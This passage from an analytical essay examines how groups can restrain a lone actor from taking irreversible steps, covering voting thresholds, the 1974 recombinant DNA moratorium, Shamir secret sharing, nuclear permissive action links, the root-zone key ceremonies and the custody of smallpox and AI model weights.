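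For the five-actor case, the different rules give these results:

| Rule that all five follow | Harmful step taken (V* = −1) | Equally good step missed (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one's own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Act only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Let the tallest decide | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Imagine a majority vote, predicting it correctly | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Pool all the estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

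Even the arbitrary rule of deferring to the tallest actor prevents nearly three-quarters of the harmful acts. These figures hold only if everybody follows the rule. If four actors follow it and a fifth ignores it, a misjudgment by either the tallest of the four or the fifth can lead to a harmful act.

A sincere altruist wants good steps taken and bad ones avoided. If a rule of deference achieves this more reliably than personal judgment does, the altruist has a reason to follow it even when its answer looks wrong. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this argument to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. In Raz's view, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would do better, by the standards that already apply to you, if you followed their directives than if you followed your own judgment.

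### The case for mavericks

Many people whom history admires broke with their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, lists Galileo; Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues in Vienna disinfect their hands in the 1840s; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The essay argues that people already conform too much, out of loyalty, instinct or fear of punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It says that where there is real danger, people should argue about the specific harm.

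Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether following the principle of conformity throughout history would have made things better. In 2013 they called what it appears to imply about Galileo embarrassing for their argument.

Most of the examples, however, do not involve a lone altruist imposing an irreversible risk on everyone else. Semmelweis's colleagues could have returned to their old habits the next day if hand-washing had failed, and other hospitals could compare the results. Galileo's critics could check his observations through a telescope. The people who opposed Tubman and Schindler were not altruists with a different estimate of the common good, and a slaveholder's disapproval is no evidence that freeing slaves does harm. Petrov's lone decision made an irreversible step less likely, so he is a better example for those who favor restraint.

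The difficult case is Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Many people had the clearance to read such documents, one leak was enough to make them public, and nobody could undo it. Most of his colleagues presumably thought leaking would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

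Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the leak. Including them seems fair, since the war was being fought in the public's name. But outsiders did not know what the papers contained, so Ellsberg would have had to imagine how they would vote if they did. An actor could also get the result they want by choosing who votes. For example, someone who wants to launch a probe could win the vote by including the trillions of people who might one day live around other stars.

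A better defence of Ellsberg is that his colleagues' silence was weak evidence against leaking. Leaking would have put them at risk of losing their careers and spending years in prison, so many would have stayed silent even if they had thought it would do good. Suppose the other fourteen scientists in the earlier example are so afraid of punishment that each would act on a favourable impression and publish only 5% of the time. If all fourteen stay silent, the chance that a lone favourable impression is right falls only from 75% to 68%. If they had been free to follow their impressions, their silence would have lowered it to less than one in a million. Before treating other people's restraint as evidence that a step is bad, an actor should therefore ask whether those people would have taken it if they had thought it was good.

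There is also reason to doubt that people simply conform too much. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined 13 experiments in which players had a private clue and could see some earlier players' choices. When the others' choices were the better guide, players ignored them more often than not. On average, they went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. A 2012 paper of the same name by Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel reanalysed mostly the same data with a more accurate measure and found a smaller bias. In their analysis, players made the right choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with 92% when they should have trusted their own clue.

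Nobody in these experiments risked a career or a friendship by disagreeing, so the results don't refute the essay's claim about social pressure. People may give in too easily to pressure and also learn too little from what others know. If so, the remedy is to make dissent safer and to pay more attention to other people's evidence, and simply telling people to conform would do neither.

Even if lone action has done more good than harm so far, Bostrom and colleagues think their argument still holds, for one of two reasons. One, suggested in the 2013 version of the paper, is that humanity may have been lucky. A long run of luck would be surprising if each lone act were a separate bet, but they may all have been part of one large bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well. This is possible, but the same explanation could reconcile the argument with almost any historical record.

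The other explanation is that the curse offset too much deference to authority. If so, following the principle could make the result worse, because it would remove only one of two opposite biases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They also admit that the principle could help the wrong people cooperate. If each boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by leaving, everyone else is better off if the bosses don't defer to one another.

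For these reasons, the principle is weakest where a small, powerful group keeps a secret from the people it affects, and where dissenters face punishment. It is strongest where many actors are free to take an irreversible step, have considered it carefully and declined. According to the essay, people in dangerous fields already understand the harm, and altruists do little of the damage. That may be true of weapons, but it is much less plausible for settling the stars. Society usually benefits from mavericks by copying the few who succeed and dropping the ideas of those who fail. That benefit is also missing in settling the stars, because it depends on society being able to recover from the failures.

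A reader of the essay suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Groups benefit from independent opinions because agreement among people who think for themselves is stronger evidence than agreement among people who defer to the same person. During a long reflection, someone who favoured an early launch could publish the case for it, recruit supporters and try to persuade the other people able to launch, but would have to wait for their agreement before launching.

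## Setting up a group decision that binds the most optimistic member

An optimistic member who promises to wait for the others' agreement has to know what counts as agreement. The group must settle who votes, what information they have when they vote, how many votes the action needs, how long the result stands and what happens to a member who ignores it.

Voting counters the curse because it makes the outcome depend on the median estimate instead of the highest. If a step needs a majority of five actors, it happens only when the third-highest estimate is positive. An enthusiast who goes from thinking the step is good to thinking it is wonderful gains no influence. If errors are symmetrical, the median is as likely to be too low as too high, so the group no longer leans towards acting. Where the actors can communicate, Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that they promote a majority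 vote, accept the result and encourage the others to accept it.

### Who votes

The simplest electorate is everyone who can take the step, since they are often easy to identify. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which this electorate looks wrong. Three actors can take a step that would affect millions of people. Two of them favour it, so a vote among the three would approve it, even though almost everyone else thinks it would do harm.

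The actors able to take the step may also be unusually keen on it, because people who thought it was a bad idea stopped developing the means. In the five-actor case, a majority vote passes the harmful step 3.1% of the time, rising to 17.5% if all five overrate the step by half a standard deviation. Adding voters who never wanted the capability would correct some of this bias, though they may know less about the step. For a probe launch, the people affected include everyone who might ever live around other stars, and nobody can poll them.

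Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to exclude some capable actors from the vote. Suppose five nations could cool the planet and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others' choices without giving up any freedom. Excluding it might also encourage nations to commit to abiding by the vote.

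In the five-actor case, the fifth nation's vote makes no difference to the danger if that nation won't be bound by the result. If it favours the step, it acts anyway. If it is opposed, the step needs three of the other four votes, whether the fifth nation votes or not. With or without its vote, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is 17%, compared with 58% if nobody is bound and 3.1% if everybody is. The other four should still ask for the fifth nation's evidence, which may be reliable even if the nation can't be trusted to keep its promises.

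### What the voters know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states Condorcet's jury theorem for an odd number of people voting on two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

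Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading report. If the shared evidence misleads most voters in one case out of ten, the majority of a million voters will still be wrong in about one case in ten. The encyclopedia considers treating votes as independent given the shared evidence. The original theorem would then require each voter to be right more often than not even when the evidence is misleading, which is seldom realistic. The encyclopedia concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that adding members does not make any group infallible.

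A second, separate investigation may therefore be worth more than a hundred extra voters who rely on the first one or share an adviser. Members can protect what independence they have by writing down their estimates before they talk. They can then exchange evidence and vote in secret.

Averaging the estimates would work even better than voting if everyone were honest, because a vote ignores the size of each estimate. But a member who wants the group to take the step could report an enormous benefit and pull the average above zero. Exaggerating doesn't help in a majority vote, so voting is safer when the members don't fully trust one another.

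### How many votes a step needs

A group can require any number of votes from one to all. In the five-actor case, honest voting gives these results:

| Votes needed out of five | Harmful step passes (V* = −1) | Equally good step passes (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Requiring a second vote removes more than two-thirds of the danger, and the group misses almost no good opportunities. Even a group that can't agree on a full voting system could adopt a rule that nobody acts without one other capable actor's support.

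Beyond that, the right number of votes depends on how much worse a mistake would be than a missed opportunity. Suppose that good and harmful steps are equally common, and that each member judges correctly 84.1% of the time, as in the table. If three members favour a step and two oppose it, the two opponents cancel two of the supporters, leaving one favourable judgment. That judgment is 5.3 times as likely if the step is good as if it is harmful, so the group should act on a three-to-two vote only if the harm would be less than 5.3 times the benefit. A four-to-one vote leaves three favourable judgments, and the ratio rises to about 149. The group should therefore require four votes if the harm would be between 5.3 and 149 times the benefit, and all five if it would be greater. If the harm would be more than about 4,200 times the benefit, even a unanimous vote is not enough evidence.

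These figures are for a single vote, but a group can usually vote again on a good step it has rejected. It cannot undo an irreversible step once it has approved it. Suppose five members vote on the same step ten times over a century, with successors judging it afresh each time. Under majority rule, a harmful step has a 27% chance of passing at least once. Under unanimity that chance falls to 0.1%, while a good step still has a 99.6% chance of passing eventually. A high threshold therefore mostly delays good steps, and the delay matters little in a long reflection.

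The weakness of unanimity is that a member who opposes the step on principle, or who wants a bribe, can block it every time instead of judging it afresh. If four of the five votes are enough, no single member can do this, and the harmful step still passes in only 2.7% of the centuries. That looks like the better rule for most groups, provided that supporters can't call a vote whenever they like, because anyone who could bring the same proposal back every month would soon win one by chance.

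### Weitzman's rule

The table assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Weitzman derives a threshold for countries that want different amounts of cooling.

Suppose the world is considering a small increase in stratospheric sulphate. Each person who wants more cooling gains b from the increase, and each person who already has enough loses c. If s is the share of people who want more, the increase does more good than harm when

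s × b > (1 − s) × c, which means s > c / (b + c)

The required share of votes is the loss from too much cooling divided by the sum of the losses from too much and too little, since b is also what a person loses when cooling falls short. If the two losses are equal, a simple majority is enough. Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. The share is then 3 / (1 + 3), so he proposes a three-quarters majority for any increase, perhaps with countries' votes weighted by population. By the same reasoning, a quarter of the votes should be enough to reduce the cooling. He writes that a more cautious person might require four-fifths for an increase, and a less cautious one two-thirds.

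With five equal countries, a three-quarters majority takes four votes, whereas three were enough in the model of honest mistakes when the harm was three times the benefit. The voters in that model are altruists who share an aim, so two votes against are evidence that the step may be bad, and three votes in favour outweigh them. The threshold is higher here because the countries have different needs, and each vote against comes from a country that will be worse off. If three countries gain 1 each and two lose 3 each, the total is −3, however well informed everyone is.

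A group that can't tell whether its members disagree about facts or about interests should use the higher threshold if the step is irreversible. Weitzman's formula comes close to requiring unanimity when the possible losses are extreme. If each loser would lose a thousand times what each winner gains, about one objector in a thousand can block the step. The right he gives a small minority to reverse course would be useless after a probe launch, so the vote beforehand has to provide all the protection.

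Weitzman himself calls the proposal almost surely naive. It assumes that everyone weighs too much cooling against too little in the same ratio and that losses grow in proportion to the error. He also admits that binding international votes have very few precedents and that he has no good answer to why a country would accept one. Unlike cutting emissions, though, cooling is so cheap that countries would not first have to agree on who pays.

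### Why unanimity can backfire

People may vote differently when the voting rule changes. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of juries, members sometimes vote against their own impressions, and the same can happen in a group that requires unanimity for an irreversible step.

Suppose the step needs all five votes, its possible harm and benefit are equally large, and each member has a favourable or unfavourable impression that is right 84.1% of the time. In the equilibrium of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a member with an unfavourable impression still votes yes 54% of the time, because her vote matters only if the other four all vote yes. A harmful step then passes 8.5% of the time and a good one 68%. If members instead vote honestly and a majority decides, a harmful step passes 3.1% of the time and a good one 96.9%.

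Under majority rule, a member has no such reason to vote against her impression. Her vote matters only if the others split two to two, and then their votes cancel out and her own impression is the best guide. Similarly, suppose the harm would be nine times the benefit and the group requires four votes out of five. If three of the others are in favour and one is against, a member with doubts should vote no, because a three-to-two split in favour is too weak to justify the risk. A threshold that fits the stakes therefore also gives members a reason to vote honestly.

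The case against unanimity is not settled. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely and unanimity beats every other rule. A committee that can discuss a step and vote again later resembles that kind of jury more than it resembles a jury that votes once in silence. However, Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Still, unanimous juries in Guarnaschelli and colleagues' experiment protected innocent defendants better than the theory predicted.

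### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974 biologists around the world stopped certain experiments because eleven of their colleagues asked them to. The episode began in 1971 at Stanford, where Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might become dangerous to people. Berg agreed to hold off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

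Berg's restraint did not stop other laboratories from pursuing similar work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a practical way to join genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, writes that virtually any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could use the method. Other scientists soon asked for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

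In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks and that worthwhile research would suffer. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

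Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone observed the moratorium. Both helped organize the meeting that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine's history gives the same account. The pause lasted seven months, until the February 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

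Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, describe how the meeting reached its decision. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organizers and session chairmen had chosen people who were doing recombinant DNA research or considering it, along with experts on its hazards. At the end of the third day, the organizers drafted a statement. On the last day, the participants debated it section by section and voted on the amended proposals by show of hands. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to resume with precautions, and some of the better-known participants objected loudly but were outvoted.

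Berg and colleagues matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and called for regular reassessment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health.

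Several things made this restraint easy to keep. It covered only two kinds of experiment, everyone could expect a decision within months, and the inventors of the method had signed. Someone who cheated would have gained only a short lead and angered colleagues. The National Library of Medicine attributes the success of the later guidelines to scientists' sense of professional duty and to the NIH's power to withdraw funding, since it paid for the vast majority of projects. A privately funded laboratory would have had less to fear from breaking the guidelines.

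Commitment weakened as the possible rewards grew. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules that came out of Asilomar while racing to clone the insulin gene. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that a worldwide pause can hold for seven months when those who wait have little to lose, but much weaker evidence about a pause that lasts centuries or requires someone to give up a galaxy.

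The vote was also less open than it looked. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, human genetic engineering and military uses. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss who would control the technology, but Yi reports that they did not invite him. Berg and Singer reply that they limited the agenda deliberately, because time was short and such applications were speculative. That is a fair defence of a four-day meeting on laboratory safety, but the same small group also chose many of the voters, set the questions, drafted the text and revised it after the vote. The participants never got to one section of the draft, which seems to have concerned how to monitor compliance.

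Most of them also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Cohen said that he would not profit personally, and the application broke no promise. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Before a group votes on an irreversible step, it should make members disclose whether their employers stand to gain from their advice, so that the other voters can judge that advice with this in mind.

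### How long the decision lasts

The 1974 signers said what should happen after their pause began, but set no date for ending it. *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes planning a long restraint in such stages. Its main example is a one-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, which the leading country would begin as AI started to improve itself rapidly. At the end of the month, leaders could extend the pause by another month, then by several, for as long as they thought necessary. The essay argues that a one-month pause is far easier to obtain than one lasting decades, and that the leading country could pause for a month on its own and still keep its lead. Each extension would draw on the latest evidence and better AI advice.

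The essay applies the same idea to a convention of all countries, which would have a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates might adopt a constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. They might finish within months or find that they need thousands of years.

A bad government could extend its rule in the same way. The essay describes hypothetical leaders who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then 40, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". One reader objected that a series of ever-longer constitutions would look like gradual lock-in. Another warned that people who favour rapid progress would see a one-month pause as the start of a very long one and oppose it. Both objections are reasonable. Extensions are safer if the people who benefit from them don't control the vote, and if opponents know from the start how to end the pause.

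Frequent renewal has its own danger, because every vote is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose five members vote each month on whether to continue a pause, the step it prevents has a true value of −1, and they judge that value afresh each time. If a simple majority can end the pause, there is a 98% chance that they will wrongly end it within ten years. If each extension is twice as long as the last, six votes cover the ten years and the chance falls to 17%. If ending the pause also takes four votes out of five, it falls to 1.6%. Real members would be more consistent, so the risk from monthly votes would be lower. But longer extensions bring back the fear of lock-in, which is a reason to cap them at something like the 20 years Forethought suggests for major laws.

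The members also have to decide what happens when a pause expires. If everyone is then free to act, a failure to agree on an extension restores the original curse, with a 58% chance that someone takes the harmful step. The group can avoid this by requiring a separate vote to authorize each irreversible step, even after the pause has ended. A pause with no rule for ending it may continue out of habit until someone loses patience and breaks it.

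### Captured votes and members who ignore the result

An outsider who wants the step might bribe or threaten some of the voters. If one of the five is captured in this way and always votes for the step, the chance that a majority passes a harmful one rises from 3.1% to 12%. With two captured votes, it is 40%. Requiring four votes gives considerable protection, lowering the chance to 1.4% with one captured vote and 6.8% with two. But it also makes it easier for an outsider to block a good step, since two captured votes are then enough to block it permanently.

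*When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, argues that a captured panel is hardest to tell from an honest one when its members all agree. It defends the rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. This rule would be strange for a group of five, because five honest members all approve a good step 42% of the time. But a hundred honest, independent members with the same accuracy would unanimously approve a good step only about once in 30 million votes. A large assembly that unanimously approved a probe launch would therefore have good reason to investigate before anyone launched.

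A member who loses even an honest vote can still act alone. The most optimistic member is the most likely both to be outvoted and to think that the others have made a terrible mistake. Weitzman's plan includes an executive body that could penalize countries for disobeying and a judicial body to settle disputes, but a country powerful enough to ignore the vote might also ignore the penalty.

The best time to obtain a commitment is before the members know which side they will be on. Weitzman would have countries choose the voting threshold at a constitutional convention, well before any of them was ready to cool the planet. At that stage, a country that will later favor cooling might accept a four-fifths rule, because the rule would also protect it from other countries' mistakes. Once it has built the aircraft or launcher, it has much more to give up by accepting the rule. An early promise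 can still fail when a new government takes over, unless the group has also made it impossible for any member to use the capability alone.

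## Splitting, guarding or removing the capability

A promise to hold off can fail when a member loses a vote, changes its mind or gets a new government, but a lock on the capability still works after that. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how nuclear-armed states would order a strike. It separates authority, the legal right to order an act, from ability, the physical means of carrying it out. A vote settles only who has the authority, so to stop a lone defector, the group also has to divide the ability, guard it or remove it.

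### Splitting a secret

Under k-of-n authorization, at least k of n keyholders must agree before anyone can use a capability. Ordinary locks are poorly suited to this. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, describes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

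Shamir's solution needs only one secret number, such as the code that unlocks a launcher. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1. Whoever sets up the scheme makes the secret the constant term, which is the polynomial's value at x = 0, chooses the other coefficients at random, and gives each keyholder one point on the curve. Any k keyholders can then reconstruct the curve and read off the secret.

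Suppose five governments want any three of them to be able to unlock a launcher, and the code is 7. The random coefficients turn out to be 3 and 2, so the polynomial is

q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The governments receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. If the first three bring their shares together, they can calculate

q(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Two governments can't work out the code, because many parabolas pass through their two points. If the first two guess that the code is 9, the third share would have to be 36, and they can't know that it is really 34.

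With ordinary whole numbers, the two would still learn a little, since their shares fit only an odd code. Shamir avoids this by dividing each share by a prime larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders, and keeping only the remainder. With the prime 11, the shares become 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The same sum now gives −26, which is 7 more than a multiple of 11, so the code is again 7. Anyone with only two shares would find all eleven possible codes equally likely. A real code would be far longer, too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility.

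In this arrangement, even the most enthusiastic government needs two others to contribute their shares. If each government contributes only when it judges the step to be good, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 57.8% to 3.1%, the same as under a majority vote, and a government that would have ignored a vote cannot act alone. Shamir also shows how to give some keyholders more weight. A company's president could hold three points and sign cheques alone, while ordinary executives hold one each and need two colleagues. A group that weighted its keys by population would have to make sure that no member had enough points to act alone.

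The scheme is vulnerable at two points, because whoever sets it up knows the whole secret and any machine that reassembles the secret holds all of it. Shamir's cheque-signing device makes a temporary copy of the key and then destroys it, so the company has to trust the device. Later methods let keyholders jointly create a key and sign with it without ever assembling it in one place.

Former keyholders are also a problem when the restraint lasts a long time. The group can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term, and the new shares won't combine with the old ones. But three old shares from the same issue still reveal the secret. If five governments each appointed a new keyholder every ten years, fifty people would have held a share within a century, and any three from the same decade could open the lock if they had kept copies. It is safer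 to change the code on the lock as well.

### Always and never

Around 1960, American inspectors visited airbases in Europe where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, ready to take off. At one German base, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked him what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

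President Kennedy halted the spread of nuclear weapons to allied bases after reading the inspectors' report, and Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, hurried to develop coded locks. These became permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Some early versions were simple combination locks designed so that two people could each know half the combination. Later ones disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock.

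According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these two aims the "always/never" dilemma. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with headquarters, and America's military chiefs resisted such locks partly for this reason. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had set the unlock code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, officers worried about being unable to launch when ordered had quietly disabled a safeguard against unauthorized launch.

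The conflict persists in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which requires designs that allow timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. The order also states that nobody can absolutely guarantee prevention.

American forces combine the locks with the two-person rule, which requires at least two screened and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. Lewis and Tertrais found that almost every nuclear-armed country claims to have a version of the rule.

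The rule divides ability among the people who carry out orders, but it does not restrain the person who gives them. Nobody holds a formal veto over an American president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains. Officers might refuse an order that seemed insane, but Lewis and Tertrais expect them to obey in the vast majority of cases. Lewis and Tertrais describe the decision as more collective in practice in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel. NATO needs its members' consensus to use nuclear weapons as an alliance, but the United States, Britain and France can each still use their own. That would be the worst feature for a group trying to prevent a lone probe launch to copy, because any member able to launch a probe before the vote could still launch one after it.

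Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that collective control makes a country's deterrence less credible to adversaries. They recommend that American presidents consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the country's top military officer when time permits, without giving any of them a veto.

A long reflection has much less need for "always". Nuclear forces must be able to launch quickly because a surprise attack could destroy them within the hour, whereas a good reason to launch a probe would still hold a year later. The reflection's keyholders could therefore require more keys than would be practical for a nuclear force, and a delay of several years between unlocking the launcher and firing it. The delay would give outsiders time to object and keyholders time to withdraw their consent.

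### The keys to the internet's directory

The root zone is the top level of the directory that matches internet names to addresses. A cryptographic key signs part of the root zone so that computers can detect forged entries. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, which coordinates internet names, looks after this key and uses it at formal ceremonies.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the key. Seven other people hold shares of a second key, which protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover that key. None of these fourteen people may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Once a year, each holder of a recovery share must prove that they still have it.

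The officers' smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI prints in the policy. The PIN adds no security, but there is no risk of an officer forgetting it. Using a known PIN here matters much less than setting a missile's code to eight zeros, because the protection comes from keeping the cards in safes and requiring several officers to attend.

Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers can't come, staff should postpone the ceremony if there is time. If the current signatures are about to expire and the officers' physical keys are unavailable, staff should drill open the safe deposit boxes and film the event. PTI's staff could therefore physically override the rule requiring the officers' consent, and the film is meant to show what they did.

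That is a sensible choice for the root zone, because expired signatures could cut off a great many users and PTI can replace a misused key. PTI also replaces the key from time to time anyway. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the latest change took place on 11 October 2026 and that the old key is due for revocation in January 2027. A probe launcher should have no such emergency procedure, since a film of an unauthorized launch would help prosecutors but would not undo the launch.

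### Smallpox and model weights

Dangerous objects are harder to divide than keys, so governments have usually collected them in a few guarded places. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Today the two official repositories are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia, and WHO teams inspect both.

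In July 2014, a scientist clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox. Six contained the virus's DNA, and in two of them the virus could still grow. As far as anyone knows, nobody had hidden them. They had sat unsecured on government property for more than thirty years after people thought every sample was accounted for, and inspectors visiting the official stocks in Atlanta and Siberia would never have seen them.

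Each of the two countries with a repository can open its own freezer without the other's consent, so the arrangement cuts the number of capable actors to two but leaves each able to act alone. A custodian may also be untrustworthy. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon while it was an official custodian.

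An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. When Anthropic strengthened its security standard in May 2025, it announced that access to the weights would require authorization from two people. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are very large, this gives security staff time to notice a theft. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

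Like the nuclear rule, two-party access restrains employees but not the head of the organization, so a company can still decide to publish its weights. Stopping a company from doing so alone would require giving at least one key to someone it doesn't control, as is done with all the root-zone keys.

### Lost keys

Every extra key that a group requires makes theft harder and accidents more serious. Suppose each of five keyholders is unavailable 5% of the time, and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one key. If these events are independent, the results are:

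| Keys needed out of five | Group can act when it wants to | Thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 22.6% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.00003% |

Shamir recommends creating 2k − 1 keys when k are needed to act, so a group with five keys would require three. The group could then act even after losing any two keys, and a thief would need to steal three. For an irreversible step, requiring four of the five is probably better. Too few keyholders would be available about one time in 44, but if a missing keyholder is only ill or travelling, the others can wait.

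Even experts can permanently lose part of a split key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members design such systems, held an online election for seven positions. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result. According to the association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, this was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read people's votes or fix the outcome. After a month of voting, one trustee had irretrievably lost his part of the key. Nobody could count the votes, so the association had to void the election and hold it again.

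The association decided that future elections would need only two of the three parts, according to CyberMaterial. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, this raises the chance of getting a result from 86% to 99.3%. But it also allows two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Requiring three of five trustees would have been better on both counts, since no two could read the votes and the count would succeed 99.9% of the time.

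PTI's yearly inventory makes more difference than most refinements to the mathematics, because small losses add up over a century. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 1% chance of losing the key in any year. If nobody checks, there is a 74% chance that fewer than three keys survive after a hundred years. If the group checks every year and replaces any lost keys, it drops below three only when at least three are lost in the same year, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening within the century.

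A lost key is also less harmful in a long reflection than in an election. If the keyholders lock themselves out of a probe launcher, humanity has to build another launcher or change the lock, and the restraint holds in the meantime. A keyholder who keeps refusing to use a working key may do more damage, so, as with votes, it is better not to require all five keys.

### Deceived keyholders

According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, on 21 February 2025, in what major news reports called the largest theft of its kind. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. The keyholders approved the transfer themselves, so the thieves didn't have to steal any keys.

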